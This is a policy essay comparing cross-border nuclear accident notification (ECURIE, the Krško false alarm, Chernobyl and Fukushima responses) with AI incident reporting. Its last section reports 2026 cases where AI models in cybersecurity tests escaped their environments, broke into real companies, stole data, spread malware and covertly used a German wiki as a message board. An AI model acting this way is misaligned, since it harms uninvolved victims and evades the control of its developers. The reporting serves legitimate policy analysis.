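The small number of requests made through the IAEA in Vienna is weak evidence that states manage alone. Reactor accidents are too rare to settle the question, and Japan got help through other channels in 2011. The convention has been most useful to countries that had an unfamiliar accident and no obvious ally to ask for help.

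## What more have neighbouring countries promised each other?

The two 1986 conventions are open to every state, so they impose duties that nearly every state could accept. Smaller groups of states have gone further. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted its own warning rules on 14 December 1987. Many pairs of neighbouring countries have also signed agreements, some before Chernobyl.

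### The European rule

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 14 December 1987* (1987), usually cited as Decision 87/600/Euratom, is the legal basis of ECURIE, the European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange. The decision's list of facilities repeats the one in the Early Notification Convention almost word for word, but the duty to report has a different trigger. A member state must report when it decides to take widespread measures to protect its own public in a radiological emergency.

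| | Early Notification Convention | Decision 87/600/Euratom |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the duty | A release, actual or likely, that could matter to health in another state | A government's decision to protect its own public on a wide scale |
| Who must report | The state with the accident | Any member that takes such measures, wherever the radioactivity came from |
| Food and drinking water | Not on the list of data | Measurements required |
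| What recipients owe | Nothing | Their own protective measures and radiation readings |
| Testing | Not mentioned | At regular intervals |

A country that banned fresh milk because of a radioactive cloud from abroad would have to tell the other members. Countries that receive a notification must also share their measurements, which the drafters of the 1986 conventions did not require.

In practice the decision leaves a gap for weapons accidents, although its wording covers accidents with any source of radioactivity. States may withhold information on grounds of national security, and the European Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that the Euratom Treaty, on which the decision is based, does not apply to military activities.

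ECURIE reaches beyond the EU. *The European Radiological Data Exchange Platform* (De Cort, 2018) listed the 28 states then in the EU, plus Switzerland, Norway and North Macedonia, as full members, and Iceland, Montenegro, Serbia and Turkey as candidates. Non-EU countries take part through a 2003 agreement, which a law in the Serbian parliament's records confirms. Officials send messages through a restricted website, with fax as a backup. According to the European Commission's *European Community Urgent Radiological Information Exchange (ECURIE)*, they may also use it for urgent news of other events with possible radiological consequences.

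### One meltdown under two rules

In the earlier example of the contained meltdown, the engineers put the chance of an explosion that would open the building at one in five. At two in the morning, the government orders everyone within five kilometres of the plant to leave.

A neighbour that received no notification could hardly prove a breach of the Early Notification Convention, because the evidence that a release was "likely" would be inside the plant. Under the European rule, it would mainly have to show that the other government ordered an evacuation. Its embassy could quickly confirm this from road closures, buses collecting families and local radio broadcasts of the order.

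The European rule still depends partly on a forecast. When the emergency comes from an accident at a listed facility, the decision also requires that a significant release has happened or is likely, a condition that the Commission's own summary of the duty leaves out. A lawyer could argue that an evacuation was only a precaution against a one-in-five chance of such a release, though that is hard to maintain once villages have been emptied. The release need not cross a border or matter to anyone abroad.

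The rule works badly when a government fails to protect its own people. If it had bound the Soviet Union in 1986, the duty would have begun with the decision to evacuate Pripyat, and the buses left less than three hours before the first high reading in Finland. The rule also gives a minister who fears an international alert a reason to delay an evacuation, although the danger to people at home would usually matter more. The 2017 ruthenium cloud would not have triggered the duty even if it had come from an EU country, because nobody needed protection from it.

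### Krško, June 2008

Krško, Slovenia's only nuclear power plant, is close to the Croatian border. At 15:07 on 4 June 2008 its operators noticed water escaping inside the reactor building from the circuit that cools the fuel. A failed seal in a valve on a narrow pipe was leaking steadily, at about three cubic metres an hour. NEK, the company that runs the plant, reported no release to the environment and no effect on anyone's health (*Information on unusual event*, 2008). The event was rated 0 on the INES scale.

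The plant declared an "unusual event", the lowest emergency level, at 15:56 and shut the reactor down over the next four hours. Slovenia's regulator did not have to activate the national emergency plan, but it called in part of its emergency team because nobody yet knew why the pipe was leaking or whether the leak would grow. At 17:38 the regulator sent an alert through ECURIE, and the Commission forwarded it to every participating country. The Slovenian government's *Annual Report 2008 on the Radiation and Nuclear Safety* gives the time of forwarding as 18:00, while *How Transparent Is Transparent Enough?*, by Perko, Turcanu and colleagues, gives 18:39.

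Between 18:35 and 19:00 the regulator also sent messages to the IAEA, Austria, Hungary, Croatia and Italy. Its staff forgot to delete the word "exercise" from the template, so the closest countries received what looked like a drill, while distant capitals received an alert about the leaking valve. The IAEA telephoned at once, and the regulator corrected the mistake.

Bellona (2008) reported that the error left Austria, Croatia and Hungary uninformed for some hours. That is doubtful for Austria and Hungary, which were EU members and should have had the ECURIE alert by 18:39 at the latest. Croatia was not yet a member and had more reason to complain. Accounts of the error differ. World Nuclear News' *'Mistakes' in incident reporting trigger media frenzy* concluded that the wrong form had gone to the EU. The more detailed timeline from Perko and colleagues puts the word "exercise" only on messages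 other than the one to the EU.

The European Commission (2008) then published the alert, saying it was doing so for transparency. The French news agency AFP had the story by 19:48. The Commission said that nobody had found a leak to the environment, but French journalists still flooded their national institute with questions, according to IRSN's *Incident dans la centrale nucléaire de Krsko en Slovénie* (2008). The Swiss emergency centre, which had heard through ECURIE, told the public that there was no danger (Nationale Alarmzentrale's *Störfall im KKW Krsko, Slowenien* (2008)). By the next morning about 50 media vans were parked outside the plant.

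Perko and colleagues analysed 207 news items from 43 outlets in 13 countries. Italian newspapers averaged 12 articles each, compared with seven per outlet in Slovenia itself. Hungarian papers ran very few, although the plant is less than 100 kilometres from Hungary. The difference seems to follow domestic politics, since Italy was debating a return to nuclear power and Hungary was not debating nuclear power. Outlets in the neighbouring countries cited politicians in 44% of their items and the Slovenian regulator in 15%. In Slovenia, nearly half the articles replaced "alert" with "alarm", and almost a fifth mentioned Chernobyl.

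### The price of an unnecessary warning

EU environment ministers were meeting in Luxembourg the next day. Slovenia's minister, Janez Podobnik, blamed "a genuine human error" and said that the regulator had apologised, as DW reported. Austria's minister said that the episode raised serious doubts about the Slovenian alarm system. Germany's minister, Sigmar Gabriel, said he preferred an unnecessary alert to too few. The Commission defended its conduct and promised to do the same next time (Trend's *EU defends Slovenia nuclear alert, promises more in future* (2008)).

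The Commission had softened its position by November, when it met the participating countries in Brussels. The meeting concluded that Slovenia had not needed to send an alert, which fits the text of the 1987 decision, since Slovenia had taken no measures to protect the public. It also found the Commission's press release too alarming. In future, minor events would be reported as information messages under a new keyword, "incident". The Commission kept the right to inform the public but agreed to consult the country concerned first.

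Gabriel had the better argument about how much harm the false alarm did. It took up a few days of officials' time and embarrassed a small country, which is minor compared with the confusion of April 1986. But the regulator had told its neighbours more than the law required, and its government had to apologise in front of 26 others. After seeing this, a regulator elsewhere might well decide not to report the next leaking valve. The new keyword was a sensible fix because it lets a country share minor news without appearing to raise an alarm.

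The keyword does not prevent an officer from taking an emergency for a drill, a mistake that could have been far worse in a real accident. An officer who takes a drill for an emergency will soon find out, but one who makes the opposite mistake may file the message and go home. At Krško a telephone call solved the problem. The error would be less likely if the template started out blank and the sender had to add "exercise".

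### Agreements between two countries

By 1988 Britain had a notification agreement with France, dating from 1983, and newer ones with Norway and Denmark, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1988). The IAEA has published a volume of such agreements, indexed by country.

Slovenia has early notification agreements with all four of its neighbours. According to Perko and colleagues, these require a state to notify its neighbour when it has to take measures to protect its own citizens. This is the European trigger, and in 2008 it also applied to Croatia, which was then outside the EU. Officials then used these channels for an event that fell far short of this trigger.

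Some neighbours also share data without waiting for an accident. Austria has no working nuclear power plant, but there are several near its borders, and its radiation warning system takes in measurements from neighbouring countries, according to country factsheets from HERCA (2024), an association of European radiation protection authorities. Austrian officials can notice a rise in radiation across the border before anyone there has decided whether to report it. The 1986 text requires a state to share its readings only after an accident has met the conditions for notification.

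### Norway and Russia

Norway's 1993 agreement with Russia covers accidents that could lead to radioactive contamination across the border, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Pauses Nuclear Safety Cooperation With Norway in the North* (2022). If that summary is accurate, the agreement has a lower threshold than the 1986 convention, because the contamination need not be significant for health.

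The agreement was of little help to Norway in December 2011, when the nuclear submarine Yekaterinburg burned for 20 hours in a dockyard near Murmansk. Norway thought Russia should have notified it, but the news reached the media first, according to Bellona. The two governments then negotiated detailed procedures, which the Norwegian government's *Agreement on notification of nuclear incidents between Norway and Russia* called an important milestone. The heads of Norway's radiation authority and of Rosatom signed them in Vienna in September 2015.

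According to the Barents Observer, these procedures name the Kola and Leningrad power plants, include ship reactors, and apply in peacetime, in a security crisis and in war. On paper, they settle whether a ship's reactor is covered and whether wartime damage counts as an "accident", both of which the worldwide text leaves open.

Russia's conduct did not change. It did not tell Norway about the fire that killed crew members on the nuclear-powered submarine Losharik off the Kola Peninsula in July 2019, or about the explosion at Nyonoksa a month later. The Moscow Times reported in 2022 that Russia had never informed Norway of any accident with a military reactor. Moscow could argue that neither event threatened to contaminate Norway, but Norway had wanted the procedures so that it would not have to learn of such events from journalists.

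Russia paused the wider cooperation on nuclear safety in June 2022. Norway's radiation authority said at the time that it would keep talking to Russian officials about matters that affected Norway's preparedness. In a later paper, the Norwegian government said it would try to keep the notification agreement but doubted how far Russia was willing to follow it. Finland ended its cooperation with Russia in 2022, after more than 30 years (Paju 2025, *Chain reaction of trust*). The Russian government also intends to leave the 2003 agreement that protected foreign donors who paid to clean up nuclear waste near Murmansk (The Barents Observer, *Russia to scrap multilateral nuclear environmental agreement*).

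The agreement with Norway is still formally in force, but most of the working contacts that surrounded it are gone. Russia would probably send some message after a serious accident at the Kola plant, because it could not hide the plume and would also owe a notification under the 1986 convention. Its record suggests it would send nothing after a fire on a submarine.

A nearby reactor gives a government a strong reason to ask for more than the worldwide treaty offers, and Norway evidently obtained a detailed agreement this way even from a difficult neighbour. How much the neighbour then reports depends more on trust. Slovenia's regulator told four countries about a leaking valve because it expected them to treat the news as routine, which proved partly wrong. An AI failure can reach a distant country as easily as an adjoining one, so a channel for AI incidents between the United States and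 China, for example, would have to rest almost entirely on trust.

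## Why did countries with the same information protect people differently?

Even when a neighbouring country reports everything promptly, other governments still have to decide what to do. After both Chernobyl and Fukushima, governments with roughly the same facts gave people very different advice.

In 1986, countries were partly improvising. According to *Response to an accident in theory and in practice*, experts had agreed on the doses that called for countermeasures but not on how many becquerels in food corresponded to them, and national plans covered only accidents at home. To turn a dose into a limit for milk, officials have to decide whose dose counts, then assume how much milk that person drinks, for how many days, and what else in their diet is contaminated.

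### Fallout and measures in 1986

Caesium-137 in the soil is the usual measure of how much fallout each place received, but it is only a rough guide to the iodine, which decayed before anyone could map it.

| Place | Caesium-137, becquerels per square metre | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Bavaria | About 20,000 near Munich, up to 100,000 in places | Applied the federal milk limit of 500 becquerels of iodine-131 per litre |
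| Hesse | Much less than Bavaria | Set a milk limit of 20 |
| Poland | About 5,000 on average | Gave iodine to 18 million people and set a milk limit of 1,000 |
| France | Over 10,000 in parts of the east, far less in the west | Announced that the country had been spared, then restricted spinach |

The Munich figure comes from the Bundestag's *Handhabung der Grenzwerte für Radionuklide in Lebensmitteln* (1986), a federal government reply to questions from the Greens. The higher figure comes from BGE's *Die Kontamination von Lebensmitteln nach der Reaktorkatastrophe von Tschernobyl*. If exposure alone had determined policy, Bavaria would have had the strictest rules in the table and Hesse some of the mildest.

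Poland ordered iodine for its children on 29 April, three days after the explosion, as a drinkable solution. Newborns got 15 mg, children up to five got 50 mg and older children got 70 mg. In some areas 75% of children had taken it within a day, and 95% eventually did, according to *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies*. The same review estimates that this reduced thyroid doses by nearly 40%. That is plausible for a late start, since the cloud had reached north-eastern Poland the day before. According to *Radiation exposure and thyroid cancer*, iodine blocks about 90% of the thyroid's uptake of radioactive iodine if people take it as the cloud arrives, but 50% if they take it six hours later. Most of the benefit must have come from blocking radioactive iodine that people breathed or drank afterwards.

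West German officials looked at the heavier fallout in the south and warned people not to take iodine tablets needlessly. But the Polish government had to decide about iodine while the reactor was still burning, without Soviet data on what might come next.

**West Germany's** Commission on Radiological Protection (SSK) recommended the limit of 500 on 2 May. The government later justified the limit by explaining that a small child who drank a litre of milk a day at the limit for a week, and also ate a kilogram of spinach a day at the limit for leafy vegetables, would receive at most 30 millisieverts to the thyroid. Few small children eat that much spinach, and the government reported that actual doses were generally below 10 millisieverts.

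Hesse's limit was 25 times stricter than the federal one. By the federal method of calculation, a child at that limit would have received a thyroid dose of a little over 1 millisievert. German rules already contained two thyroid dose values, neither of them meant for fallout from abroad. One was 0.9 millisieverts for the normal running of nuclear plants, and the other was 150 millisieverts for accidents. The commission (SSK) weighed both in *Reaktorunfall in der UdSSR* (1986). Hesse in effect chose the value for normal running, and the federal experts chose a fifth of the value for accidents.

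Some districts made their own rules. Heavy rain had brought down a lot of radioactivity in Konstanz, on the Swiss border, and the district head and the local dairy agreed on a limit of 100 becquerels for milk. University physicists tested the milk, and the dairy made cheese from any that exceeded the limit, since the iodine would decay while the cheese ripened (Czada, in *Politiikka ja hallinto ydinvoimapoliittisen kriisin aikana*).

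**France** took the opposite line. On 6 May its agriculture ministry announced that the country was so far from Chernobyl that it had received no fallout. That was false for Alsace, the southern Alps and Corsica. The ministry's judgement that the health risk was low was easier to defend, since French doses were small by any standard, but anyone with a good detector could disprove its claim about fallout. Renn, in *Public responses to Chernobyl*, reports that 63% of French people thought the government was withholding information. He also notes that milk on sale in France would have been banned in Germany, and milk on sale in Bavaria would have been banned in Hesse.

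### Food at the border

The European Community worried mainly that its members would block one another's food. On 6 May the Commission recommended a common iodine limit for milk of 500 becquerels, to fall by half after ten days and again after twenty. On 12 May ministers approved a temporary ban on food from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. On 30 May they replaced it with limits on caesium in imports, 370 becquerels per kilogram for milk and baby food and 600 for everything else.

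Scientific advisers had recommended a limit of 1,000, according to Gray (1991) in *Chernobyl: A Policy Response Study*. Gray, a Commission official, explains that ministers set a lower one partly because of their trading partners' limits, such as the 370 the United States had just adopted. Limits based on later calculations by the Community's own experts would have allowed about eight times as much caesium as the import rules did.

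Countries in Southeast Asia and Australasia set the strictest limits on radioactivity in food. The Philippines allowed 22 becquerels in a kilogram of milk powder and Singapore allowed none, although hardly any fallout had reached either country. Some of these limits were lower than the natural radioactivity of the food. Governments in the region could be this strict because they could buy from Australia and New Zealand instead.

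The emergency limits proved hard to remove. The Community renewed them repeatedly, and Strahlentelex (2010) reported an extension to March 2020. A new regulation in 2020 kept them.

After Fukushima, the European Union applied limits it had prepared for a future accident, which were looser than those still in force for food from the countries around Chernobyl. For about two weeks in spring 2011, most food from Japan could contain 1,250 becquerels of caesium per kilogram, while the limit for food from the Chernobyl region was 600. foodwatch's *Vergleich der Grenzwerte für radioaktive Stoffe bei Importen aus Japan* (2011) compares the limits. In April the EU cut the limit for Japanese food to 500 to match Japan's own.

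Fifty-five countries and regions restricted Japanese food at some point. The United States lifted its restrictions in September 2021 and the EU in August 2023. South Korea banned fish from eight prefectures in 2013 and successfully defended the ban at the World Trade Organization in 2019.

### Twenty kilometres or eighty

Japan ordered everyone within 20 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi to leave on 12 March 2011, and on 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at first said these steps were similar to what it would suggest in the United States, but on 16 March it advised Americans within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant to leave.

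The NRC's letter to Senator Jim Webb (2011) describes the two computer runs behind that advice. The first assumed that Unit 2's containment had failed completely and that its contents escaped unfiltered for ten hours, in light winds and some rain. The second combined three units, assuming damage to 30% of the fuel in Units 2 and 3 and all of the fuel in the Unit 4 storage pool.

The pool was frightening because it held an entire, recently unloaded reactor core. An explosion had wrecked the building around it on 15 March, and American experts feared that the water had drained or boiled away. Without water, the fuel could overheat and its metal cladding could catch fire, with no containment above it. But the pool still had water, and TEPCO later removed the fuel almost intact.

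None of this was measured. An NRC spokesman told Time that "we don't have exact data on what is coming out of the plant". The first run used an assumed release of about 700 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 93 of caesium-137. Under the INES scale's weighting, that totals about 4,400 petabecquerels, nearly six times Japan's later estimate for the whole accident and not far below the Chernobyl release.

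In that run, the dose at 80 kilometres was still 81 millisieverts, and American guidelines call for protective action at 10 millisieverts. The run stopped at 80 kilometres, so it did not show how far away people would have been safe.

Nearly all of the disagreement between the two countries was about how much radioactivity would escape. Their dose limits also differed, with Japan's guideline for evacuation set at 50 millisieverts, five times the American one. But the NRC's projected dose at 80 kilometres was 81 millisieverts, which is above both limits. If Japanese officials had accepted the NRC's assumptions, their own guideline would also have called for evacuation beyond 80 kilometres.

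Japan's government privately had the same fears. On 25 March Shunsuke Kondo, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people 170 kilometres or more away might have to leave.

Britain reached a third answer. According to the BBC (2011), John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the embassy in Tokyo on 15 March that the 20-kilometre zone was "sensible and proportionate" and that a 30-kilometre zone would be extremely safe. His advisory group agreed unanimously that Britons need not leave the Tokyo area even in a reasonable worst case. Two days later the Foreign Office told Britons there to consider leaving. Tozen Union's *18 March, 1600hrs, British Embassy Briefing* records Beddington explaining that the reactors had been the concern at the start of the week, and that the fuel pools had since become a main reason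 for the change. Wright (2011), in *British ministers 'spooked' by chief scientific advisor*, reported that events had overtaken his worst case within 24 hours and that this delayed the advice to leave.

The worst contamination fell in a strip to the north-west, which matched none of the circular zones governments had drawn. In April Japan told people to leave villages well beyond 30 kilometres from the plant, though 20 kilometres was ample in most other directions. In June the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cited the extra evacuations as a sign that 50 miles had been appropriate, but they show only that 20 kilometres was too little in one direction.

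### What drove the differences

Slides from ANCCLI (2014), the French association of local nuclear information committees, list the technical reasons. European countries used different dose criteria, methods for estimating a release, models of its spread, and planning zone sizes. They had drawn up their plans "without giving great priority to cross-border issues".

The main reason differed from case to case. Washington and Tokyo differed because they assumed different releases of radioactive material, while Hesse and Bonn differed because they chose different dose limits. There is little sign that the weather models mattered much in either case. Two governments that received the same report of an AI system out of control would presumably also disagree most about what it might do next.

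Officials' caution about their own citizens is hard to separate from their scientific judgement, because it affects how pessimistic they are willing to be. About two million people lived within 80 kilometres (50 miles) of Fukushima Daiichi. Very few were American, so the United States could advise all its citizens there to leave with almost no difficulty, while Japan would have had to find homes for two million people. The NRC denied having a double standard. Scientific American quotes its operations chief, Bill Borchardt, as saying that in the United States "we would go out to 50 miles". But American evacuation plans covered only 10 miles, and nobody has tried to move everyone within 50 miles of an American plant.

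Politics shaped West Germany's response because no statute covered fallout from abroad and federal ministries could only recommend limits. Officials also worried about who would have to pay compensation. Hesse's environment minister, Joschka Fischer, belonged to the anti-nuclear Greens, while the federal governing parties faced state elections in farming regions. In December 1986 parliament passed a law to allow coordinated national action, according to BfS's *Development of emergency preparedness in Germany*. Denmark, which had given up its own plans for nuclear power, had some of the mildest measures in Europe. According to Renn, its government was the only one that environmentalists did not accuse of playing down the danger.

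Governments also knew little about one another's decisions. In July 1986 a British minister told parliament that nobody had officially notified Britain of the milk limits in the other Community countries (Hansard). The Early Notification Convention would not have helped, because it places no obligations on the countries downwind.

### Too little and too much

The evidence of harm from too little protection comes mainly from the Soviet Union, where children kept drinking contaminated milk. Thyroid cancer in children rose sharply in Belarus and Ukraine, which led Germany to lower the radiation dose at which it would hand out iodine tablets. Nobody has shown a comparable rise in children in western Europe, even in the places with the loosest rules.

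Iodine tablets seem to do little harm. Polish doctors reported few side effects and a temporary change in the hormone levels of some newborns. Miharu, a town in Fukushima prefecture, gave out tablets in 2011, and 55.5% of the children in a later study had taken them. *Stable Iodine Intake and Thyroid Screening Outcomes After the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* found that these children did no better or worse in thyroid screening than the others, but radiation doses were so low that the study could hardly have found a benefit. A companion study, *No significant association between stable iodine intake and thyroid dysfunction in children*, found no damage over seven years.

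Evacuation is far more dangerous. About 50 patients died during or soon after the removal of hospitals and care homes from the 20-kilometre zone, many of them on long bus journeys without medical staff. Fukushima prefecture attributes more than 2,300 deaths to the strain of the disaster and displacement, more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there. Evidence that radiation made residents ill is much weaker. In 2015 the epidemiologist Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues reported an excess of thyroid cancer among Fukushima's children and blamed radiation, but many specialists dispute the finding, and the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation attributes no illness among residents to radiation. A wider evacuation zone is therefore not automatically safer, but this doesn't prove that Japan should have left people where they were, since some would have received higher doses and nobody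 knew how the accident would end. The blog Atomic Insights argues that the American advice added to the stress of Japanese people who had not been ordered to leave, which is likely, though nobody has measured it.

Confusing advice also caused harm. Greek doctors estimated that women ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies after Chernobyl, although doses in Greece were far too low to threaten a fetus. Renn lists reports of more abortions in Austria and Italy, overdoses of iodide, and panic buying in Greece that came close to rioting. He also found that the Germans who most needed to change their diet were no more likely to do so than anyone else.

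Overcautious food limits mostly cost money. Venezuela rejected 6,000 tons of Irish and Danish beef in 1987 because of one sample. Dutch inspectors later tested more than 600 packs and found one above 600 becquerels.

### Follow the accident country first

In October 2014 the radiation protection association HERCA and its counterpart for nuclear regulators, WENRA, agreed on a common procedure. The *HERCA-WENRA Approach for a better cross-border coordination of protective actions* (2014) describes it as voluntary. Under it, neighbouring countries prepare together in advance. In the first hours of an accident, they recommend the same measures as the country where it happened, which a Nordic presentation by NKS sums up as "we do the same". Once there are enough data, the countries write a joint report on the situation and base later measures on it.

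Under this rule, a village on one side of a border would not be told to shelter while the next village carried on as normal. But neighbours would also copy the accident country's mistakes. In 1986 they would have copied the Soviet Union, which waited a day and a half to evacuate Pripyat.

The procedure therefore has a fallback for a severe accident in which WENRA expects "little or no confirmed information" to be available. Authorities would start by evacuating people within 5 kilometres and using sheltering and iodine tablets out to 20. They should also be able to extend evacuation to 20 kilometres, and sheltering and iodine tablets to 100. A government with such a plan could act on the first night without guessing the state of a fuel pool.

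Adoption has been patchy. HERCA tested an early version before the agreement and offered it as a way to meet the EU's requirement that members cooperate in emergencies. Five years later, HERCA (2019) published a glossary because countries were reading parts of the approach differently. Its 2024 fact sheets still describe separate national arrangements. In Austria, for example, the climate and social affairs ministries decide on protective measures together. No European reactor accident has yet tested the approach.

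The approach would not have settled the dispute of March 2011 either, because it deals with neighbouring countries protecting people on their own territory, and the United States was advising its citizens inside Japan.

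## Which AI incidents cross borders, and who must report them today?

In 2026, AI models broke into the real computers of outside organisations during tests at several companies. The harm was limited, so they were not AI emergencies, but these break-ins are the closest events so far to a release across a boundary. In most cases the victims did not know until somebody told them.

### Break-ins during tests

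On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own test records.

Developers use an exercise called capture the flag to measure how well a model can attack computers. The model has to break into a mock system and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some exercises built by Irregular, an AI security company, connected to the internet.

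According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day. By the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

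In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude took credentials and several hundred rows of data from the real company. In another, Claude put malicious software in a public repository. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose systems Claude then entered. The second case most resembles a radioactive plume, because Claude did not choose the 15 systems and they could have been in any country. Anthropic did not say where any of the victims were.

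In August, while collecting records for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July it had thought the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but in September it concluded that the models had dismissed good evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly. The first official account was milder than the later one, as with Japan's INES ratings in 2011.

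On 5 August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company. Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had finished investigating, according to Fortune (2026). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter asking Meta for a time-stamped account and the date it had told the victims.

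Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Google confirmed this on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular had told the developers concerned in late July. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, said the company had made sure the three victims knew. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that she explained the public silence by saying "the model acted appropriately". Gemini had stopped when it identified the systems as belonging to real companies, and had taken no data.

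| Developer | Break-in | Developer learned | Victims told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three cases | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September | September |
| Meta | Probably May | Late July | No date published | 5 August |
| Google | May | Late July | No date published | 18 September |

The date for Meta comes from Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), which puts all the Irregular cases in May. Anthropic's own dates show that not all of them were in May.

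Most of the delay came before the developers knew about the break-ins. Anthropic took three months to notice the one in April and about seven to notice the one in January. It then moved quickly and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular told the other developers, Anthropic's competitors, by the end of the month. Operators of reprocessing plants still have no comparable account of what failed in the 2017 ruthenium release.

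Google's reason for staying silent is harder to accept. Its model may have behaved better than Anthropic's, but the test environment had the same fault, and anyone else running tests online had an interest in knowing about it. The owners of the systems did hear about it, and telling them was more urgent.

None of the three companies has named a victim's country. The clearest foreign victim is a German wiki, in another OpenAI case. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported on 7 September that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over the wiki earlier in the year and used it as a message board, and that the company had kept this quiet for weeks.

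In one case a government body knew first. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. If a treaty required the developer's home state to warn others, the duty would have fallen on the United States, although the test was British. Under the 1986 rule, which is based on where the activity takes place, it would have fallen on Britain.

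### What the reporting laws require

Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, but these reports all go from a company to a regulator. The European Union's AI Act has rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

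| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | The same, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same |
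| California, SB 53 | Harm from stolen model weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety agency in the 24-hour case |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

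A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Illinois has passed a law similar to California's. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

California's law probably did not cover the summer's break-ins. Nobody was hurt, and the provision on deception would not apply because Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done. The EU code fits better because its cybersecurity category includes attacks that involve the developer's model. If the break-ins were serious enough, Anthropic had to send the AI Office a first report by 29 July, the day before it told the public. Google's would have been due in early August, six weeks before its public confirmation.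 Such reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company sent one.

No law in the table requires a government to report an AI incident to another country's government. The closest is Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires national authorities to notify the European Commission immediately of any serious incident involving a "high-risk" system, such as one that controls a power grid. The Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the rules for those systems. In California, the emergency office may forward reports to the federal government but does not have to.

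A country's chance of being warned therefore depends largely on its market. A German regulator may hear about an accident at an American company because the company sells its models in Europe and must report the accident to the AI Office. Kenya and Brazil would have to rely on the company or the US government to tell them voluntarily.

### Rules that wait for harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules like these would catch the incidents that matter. They drew up a test that decides whether an incident needs an international response, using ideas from public health, finance and aviation as well as from AI law. An assessor asks these questions in order:

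- Did an AI system contribute to the incident?
- Do the rules exclude the field, as many exclude military uses?
- Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did somebody steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it?
- Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones, so that the assessor should judge them together?
- What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
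- Does containing it require international coordination?
- Has it done permanent damage that will affect other countries?
- If it was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that other systems share?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the assessor escalates the incident immediately, even if no one has been harmed. Otherwise, the assessor escalates it if the harm is severe and crosses borders. Less serious incidents may lead to an alert, which means sharing information or offering support, and the assessor discards the rest.

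The researchers then applied the test to ten incidents. Five were rated "escalate": a Chinese-linked espionage campaign that used Claude, mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the Grok chatbot, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. The two that led to alerts were an exposed database on a platform for AI agents and an agent that publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in India in which the role of AI was unconfirmed, military targeting, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

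Gomez and colleagues compared the test with existing law and found that most legal triggers require confirmed harm. In California, developers must report the theft of a model's weights only once it has led to harm. A developer can see the theft but not what the thief does afterwards, so it may never learn that it has a duty to report. By the time the harm is visible, it may be too late to prevent it. The provision on deceptive models was the only one they found that applies without confirmed harm, and no binding AI rule required developers to report near misses.

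States must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox or a few other diseases, without having to show that it will spread. Under the Early Notification Convention, a likely release of radioactive material is enough to start the duty to notify, but a contained meltdown may not be.

This finding is more solid than the test results because it rests on the wording of the laws, which anyone can check. The EU code weakens it somewhat by listing the theft of weights as a cybersecurity breach. The test covered only ten cases, and the same researchers designed and applied it. They also report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the fourth severity level in any category on a quantified scale. Both still passed the severity question, which requires that level, so the results evidently depended partly on the researchers' judgement.

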